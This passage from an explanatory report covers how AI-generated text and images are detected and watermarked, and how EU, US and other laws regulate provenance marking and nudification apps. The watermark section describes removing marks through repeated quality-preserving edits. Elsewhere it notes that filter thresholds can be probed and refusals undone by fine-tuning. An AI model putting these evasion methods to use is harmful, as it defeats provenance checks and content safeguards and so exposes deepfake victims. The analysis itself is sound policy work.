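A detector is a classifier trained on generated and human-made work. It doesn't require cooperation from the company that made the model, so it is the only one of the three methods that can work when the user of an open-weight generator has switched off every mark.

Trained detectors are the least dependable way to recognise generated text. Anthropic mentions two habits they can pick up in AI writing, frequent use of the word "quietly" and sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y". People write such sentences too, and the next model may lose the habit. Dathathri and colleagues report that text detectors perform inconsistently, do badly on kinds of text they weren't trained on, and may wrongly flag the writing of certain groups more often, such as people writing in a second language. The differences may shrink as models write more like people, so the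 makers of detectors have to keep retraining them.

Image detectors have similar problems with new generators and edited files. Gowal and colleagues consider detectors generally less reliable than marks. They write that, in early results, an image detector OpenAI presented in 2024 was rather fragile when someone altered the picture. Even a correct detection often doesn't show which generator made the picture.

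As with filters, the share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends partly on how common generated content is. If a model wrote 100 of a school's 1,000 essays, a detector that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others will flag 135 essays, a third of which students wrote themselves.

People don't do much better unaided, as their 58 percent success rate with AI art suggests. Mukherjee and Chang's statistical test compares groups of pictures, so it might help a gallery examine a portfolio. It would probably be less useful to a newsroom, which usually has to decide about a single photograph.

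### Can a watermark survive every change?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under plausible assumptions, no watermark can withstand every change that preserves quality. To remove a watermark, an attacker needs two tools. One makes small random changes that often preserve quality, such as rewriting a sentence or repainting part of a picture. The other judges whether the result is still good.

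An attacker can remove a watermark by repeatedly changing the output and keeping only the changes that preserve its quality. After enough rounds, the output is close to a random choice from all the good answers to the same request. A useful watermark has to leave nearly all of those answers unmarked, or its detector would constantly flag human work, so the result almost certainly has no mark. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

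The proof assumes that a series of small changes can turn any good answer into practically any other. This is more plausible for an essay than for a short factual answer, but a short factual answer can hardly carry a watermark anyway. The attack also needs many rounds, which take time and computation. But judging and editing a text is often easier than writing it, so a weaker model without a watermark may be able to remove the watermark from a stronger model's output. The theorem also applies to more sophisticated watermarks.

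Although watermarks can be removed, most people don't try to remove them. Someone who shares a generated picture because it is funny leaves the mark in place, and a platform can then label the picture. A company can also use the marks to keep its own model's output out of the next model's training data. Marks can survive when a competitor trains a model on the marked text. Sander and colleagues report that a model trained this way inherits a detectable trace of their watermark.

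This is useful, but it helps little against the misuses described earlier. A fraudster has good reason to avoid a mark by paraphrasing a letter or writing it with an open-weight model, and the victim of a fake sexual image suffers whether or not the image is marked. Marks can even mislead if people start to assume that every unmarked picture is genuine. They are least effective against the people regulators worry about most, and work best for tracing careless users and telling honest ones apart.

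### The European duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put generative systems on the market under their own name, to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format so that others can detect where it came from. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). That qualification matters because current detectors miss many marked texts.

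The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists several exceptions, including source code, very short outputs, standard editing such as minor corrections, and data that only other machines will process. The duty also applies to companies outside the EU if people use the output in the EU.

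Viewers learn nothing directly from a mark that only software can read, so the Act separately requires professional users to label deepfakes visibly. People who make deepfakes for private, non-professional purposes are exempt.

A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June, explains how to comply. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, the code says providers should combine digitally signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark, while fingerprinting or logging is optional. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC knows of no other technology that meets the metadata requirements. The code doesn't require watermarks in texts of fewer than 200 tokens, roughly the length at which the worked example above first gives strong evidence.

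The European Commission (2026) reports that 103 organisations had signed the part for providers by 18 November. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs. Neither Midjourney nor the company behind Grok is on the list. The law still applies to them, but they have to show in another way that they comply, and may face more questions from the authorities.

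The largest providers now use these marks:

| Company | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID in Gemini | SynthID |
| OpenAI | textGrain in ChatGPT in the EU, optional for developers | C2PA and SynthID |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID, worldwide | C2PA on supported files |

Desyatirikov found in Anthropic's list that the company had extended its watermark to older models by early November. OpenAI does not mark images from some older models that it plans to withdraw soon, and the marks vary by product for its models on Microsoft's cloud service.

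Watermarking works less well for open-weight models, because whoever runs one can usually leave out the watermark. Researchers have trained models to produce a watermark through their weights alone, but users can still try to remove it by training the model further, or choose another model.

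## What can laws and outside inspectors reach?

A rule works only if it applies to the people who control the step it is meant to change. For example, the duty to mark generated content applies to the companies that supply generative systems, so it has little effect on someone who runs a downloaded model and turns off the watermark. At least seven kinds of people or organizations control some part of the process from training to publication.

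| Actor | Controls | Doesn't control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, refusal training, whether to publish the weights | What others do with published weights |
| Host of the model | Filters, logs, accounts, withdrawal | Copies on other computers |
| App maker | Hidden instructions, buttons, choice of model | How someone else trained that model |
| App store or search engine | How easily people find the app | Whether its website stays up |
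| Payment firm | How easily the app can charge | Free tools |
| Platform | How far a picture spreads | Pictures that nobody posts there |
| User | The prompt, the uploaded photograph, the first use of the result | Copies that others pass on |

One company can fill several of these roles. xAI trained Grok, hosted it and owned the network that published its pictures. When someone runs a model on a home computer, the user is also the host, so an inspector has no company to ask for logs.

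### The EU ban on nudification systems

EU law used to deal with deepfakes only indirectly, as violations of privacy and transparency, according to Euronews (2026). An explicit ban has applied since 2 December 2026 under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. One of the regulation's two prohibitions covers AI systems that make or alter realistic pictures, video or sound showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, unless that person has freely and explicitly consented. The other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

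Companies may not supply systems whose purpose is to make such material, including nudify apps. A company also breaks the ban by supplying a general-purpose generator if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's introduction suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, adding filters, limiting use, detecting abuse and providing a way to report it. No single measure is compulsory, but the measures a company chooses must together match the state of the art and either prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The company must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

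The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its duties, but not from its bans. For a system with public weights, a lot will depend on how "significant technical modification" is interpreted. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of pictures probably counts as significant, while deleting the line of code that starts a filter probably doesn't. Adding a ready-made file from another site might or might not count. Because nobody can recall downloaded copies, it matters that a company's corrections need only be reasonable given how it released the system.

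The ban is narrower than its nickname suggests. It doesn't cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people that show no intimate parts or explicit activity. Images made in response to "Put her in a bikini", the typical request to Grok in January, would therefore often fall outside the prohibition on intimate images of adults.

A generator can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it has consented. Under the regulation, a system intended to make intimate pictures of real people should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

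### Who counts as a user

The regulation also bans using a system to make this material, even if the system itself is lawful, but it doesn't cover accidental results. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. However, the ban on use applies to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of that word excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. So a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home probably falls under national criminal law instead.

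Those laws vary a good deal. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) reports that England and Wales made it an offence to create or solicit an intimate image of someone without their consent. South Korea punishes creating sexual deepfakes with up to seven years in prison, and possessing or watching them with up to three. Australia's federal law applies to sending sexual deepfakes. Britain also has new offences of making or supplying nudification tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on them.

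A law against creating a picture can apply to one made on a private computer, but the police have to find out about it first. A law against supply has far fewer targets, and they are easier to find because they have to advertise.

### Fines and the first days of enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, as Jarovsky points out, the lower of the two applies. A small site with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000, and an order to withdraw from the market may be the more serious threat.

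National authorities are the main enforcers of the EU ban, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is solely responsible for companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, and for systems built into very large platforms or search engines. Its responsibility covers both ChatGPT's image generator and Grok inside X. This arrangement also closes a gap that remains in Britain, where Ofcom is investigating X but not the company that built Grok.

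On the afternoon the EU's ban on AI nudification took effect, nine of the ten leading sites were still online. The only one that seemed to be offline was governed by Estonian law. The sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. These figures come from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, whose analysis for Green members of the European Parliament appears in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

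A check on the first afternoon can't show whether enforcement works. The AI Office, for instance, must send a company preliminary findings before ruling against it. The number of visits also isn't the number of pictures, and one person may account for many visits. But the EU had published the law in July, so the operators had more than four months to add safeguards or block European visitors, and nine of the ten sites stayed online. The Estonian case fits the expectation that a company based in the EU is easier to reach, though it is only one case.

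When a site's operator is out of reach, authorities can turn to the companies that lead people to it. On 2 December the European Commission sent formal questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The companies have to explain how they assessed the risk that nudification apps spread through their services and what they did about it. The questions are based on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and don't imply that the companies have broken it.

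The Commission says that app stores are often the main way people get these apps. Offlimits' *10 Nudify websites examined* (2025), a Dutch study, found no app in Apple's or Google's store that was specifically for making nudes, while a Google search immediately led to sites that compared and promoted nudify websites. Both accounts can be true if the apps in the stores present themselves as ordinary photo editors. A store would then have to test what an app does, because it couldn't tell from the description.

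The Commission also published draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027. It notes that its existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation. The same presumably applies to the new guidelines.

### Removing pictures after publication

The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether they are real photographs or computer-made forgeries. The maximum prison sentence for publication is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms built around users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission,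 a consumer protection agency, enforces this duty.

The removal duty doesn't depend on which model made the picture or where its maker lives, so it works equally well for open-weight models. Victims don't have to prove that AI was involved. But nothing happens until someone finds the picture and reports it, and 48 hours is long enough for thousands of people to save a copy. A new picture generated from the same photograph isn't an identical copy, so the victim has to report it separately. The duty also doesn't help with pictures shared only in private messages. The EU ban could prevent some of these pictures from being made, if the authorities can reach the supplier.

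### What an inspector learns at each level of access

Most outsiders have access only to a model's outputs. They can enter prompts and count the forbidden results, or study what users have published. In the Grok episode, outsiders could estimate how many sexualised pictures the account had posted, but not how many requests the filters had stopped or what people had made in the separate app.

Even public data can be hard to get. The Digital Services Act gives researchers who study certain risks the right to access public data from very large platforms. When AlgorithmWatch requested such data for its work on nudification tools, Apple and Google provided access and X refused. At the end of 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for denying researchers public data. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* calls the fine a positive but hesitant step.

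With filter settings and logs, an inspector can find out which layer stopped a request, what threshold the company chose and whether it loosened the threshold after complaints. The inspector can also review a sample of blocked requests to estimate how many were blocked by mistake. Harmful requests that the filter missed are harder to count because they weren't flagged. The inspector has to draw a random sample from everything that got through, and if only one in ten million of those requests is harmful, even a large sample may contain none.

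An inspector with access to the weights can test the model without its filters and measure how much fine-tuning it takes to undo a refusal. The model's activations can also show that a concept the developer tried to remove is still partly there. These tests don't show how the product behaves with its filters and hidden instructions in place.

Inspectors can learn things from the training data that they can't learn from the weights. They can compare the data with lists of known abuse images, count duplicates and check whether the developer filtered it as described. But a model trained on clean data can still combine what it learned in harmful ways.

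The AI Office has strong powers over the systems it supervises. It can order a company to give access to a system, explain it, and keep data such as incident logs, which might otherwise be gone before anyone asks for them. It can also enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. Outside experts may assist. How much the Office learns will depend on whether it has enough people who can interpret what they find.

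### Why tests can't show that something never happens

An inspector who enters 3,000 prompts asking for forbidden pictures and gets none can be fairly confident that the failure rate for prompts of this kind is below 0.1 percent. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of getting none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. As a rule of thumb, *n* independent tests without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. A limit of one in a million therefore requires about three million tests without a failure, and no finite number of tests can bring the limit to zero.

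The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones people will use, but users whose prompts fail will try wordings the inspector never thought of. The company may change a filter the day after the test. It could also treat an inspector's account more strictly than others, so inspectors should run some of the tests from ordinary accounts.

An inspector who has a language model's weights can sometimes check for a particular text by computing its probability, without sampling any outputs. Researchers do this to look for memorised books. But the inspector has to specify the text in advance, and many image generators don't provide an equivalent probability for images.

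Under the EU ban, a "reproducible" outcome is one that testers can obtain again. A general-purpose generator's safeguards can be adequate if they make the banned material sufficiently unlikely, without proof that the generator never fails. The regulation gives no figure for how unlikely the material must be, so a company and an inspector could agree on a measured rate and still disagree about whether it is legal.

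Testing whether a model will produce child abuse material raises a legal problem, because the test creates a criminal image if the safeguard fails. The regulation permits such testing where national law provides a defence. Tests for adult nudity are simpler, since testers can use photographs of people who have consented.

### Privacy, trade secrets and free expression

Logs contain intimate conversations, as well as photographs of people who never used the product. An authority that collects them in bulk would create a new risk for the victims it wants to protect. Inspectors can reduce this risk by working with small samples on the company's premises, and the AI Office may use what it collects only to enforce the AI Act. Removing names protects people less in pictures than in text, because a face identifies someone without a name. Proof of consent can create the same risk, since a site may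 have to store a person's identity alongside their nude pictures.

Companies also have good reasons to protect their secrets. A competitor could use leaked weights without paying for the training, and an attacker could use a filter's exact settings to find prompts that score just below the threshold. Neither reason rules out inspection in a secure room by people bound to confidentiality. The AI Office must publish its decisions against companies, with due regard for confidential information. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that a draft EU procedure would let an accused company see its case file only through outside advisers. This would protect other companies' secrets but make it harder for the accused company's own engineers to spot a mistake in the evidence.

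Free-expression critics object that rules or cautious companies might suppress lawful pictures. EU lawmakers reply that the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people without their consent, and still allows cartoons and many artistic nudes. But the ban has no general exception for satire. It covers a realistic nude of a politician even in an absurd setting, because the test is whether the person looks real.

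A greater danger to lawful expression may come from how companies comply. A company that risks 7 percent of its turnover for missing a forbidden picture, but nothing comparable for blocking a medical drawing, has a reason to set its filter too strictly. The Take It Down Act creates a similar imbalance. Platforms have two days to decide and are not liable for removing a lawful picture in good faith, so their safest policy is to delete whatever people report, even if the report is false. Regulators could counter this by requiring companies to publish their rates of mistaken blocks and missed harm, and by giving people a quick way to appeal.
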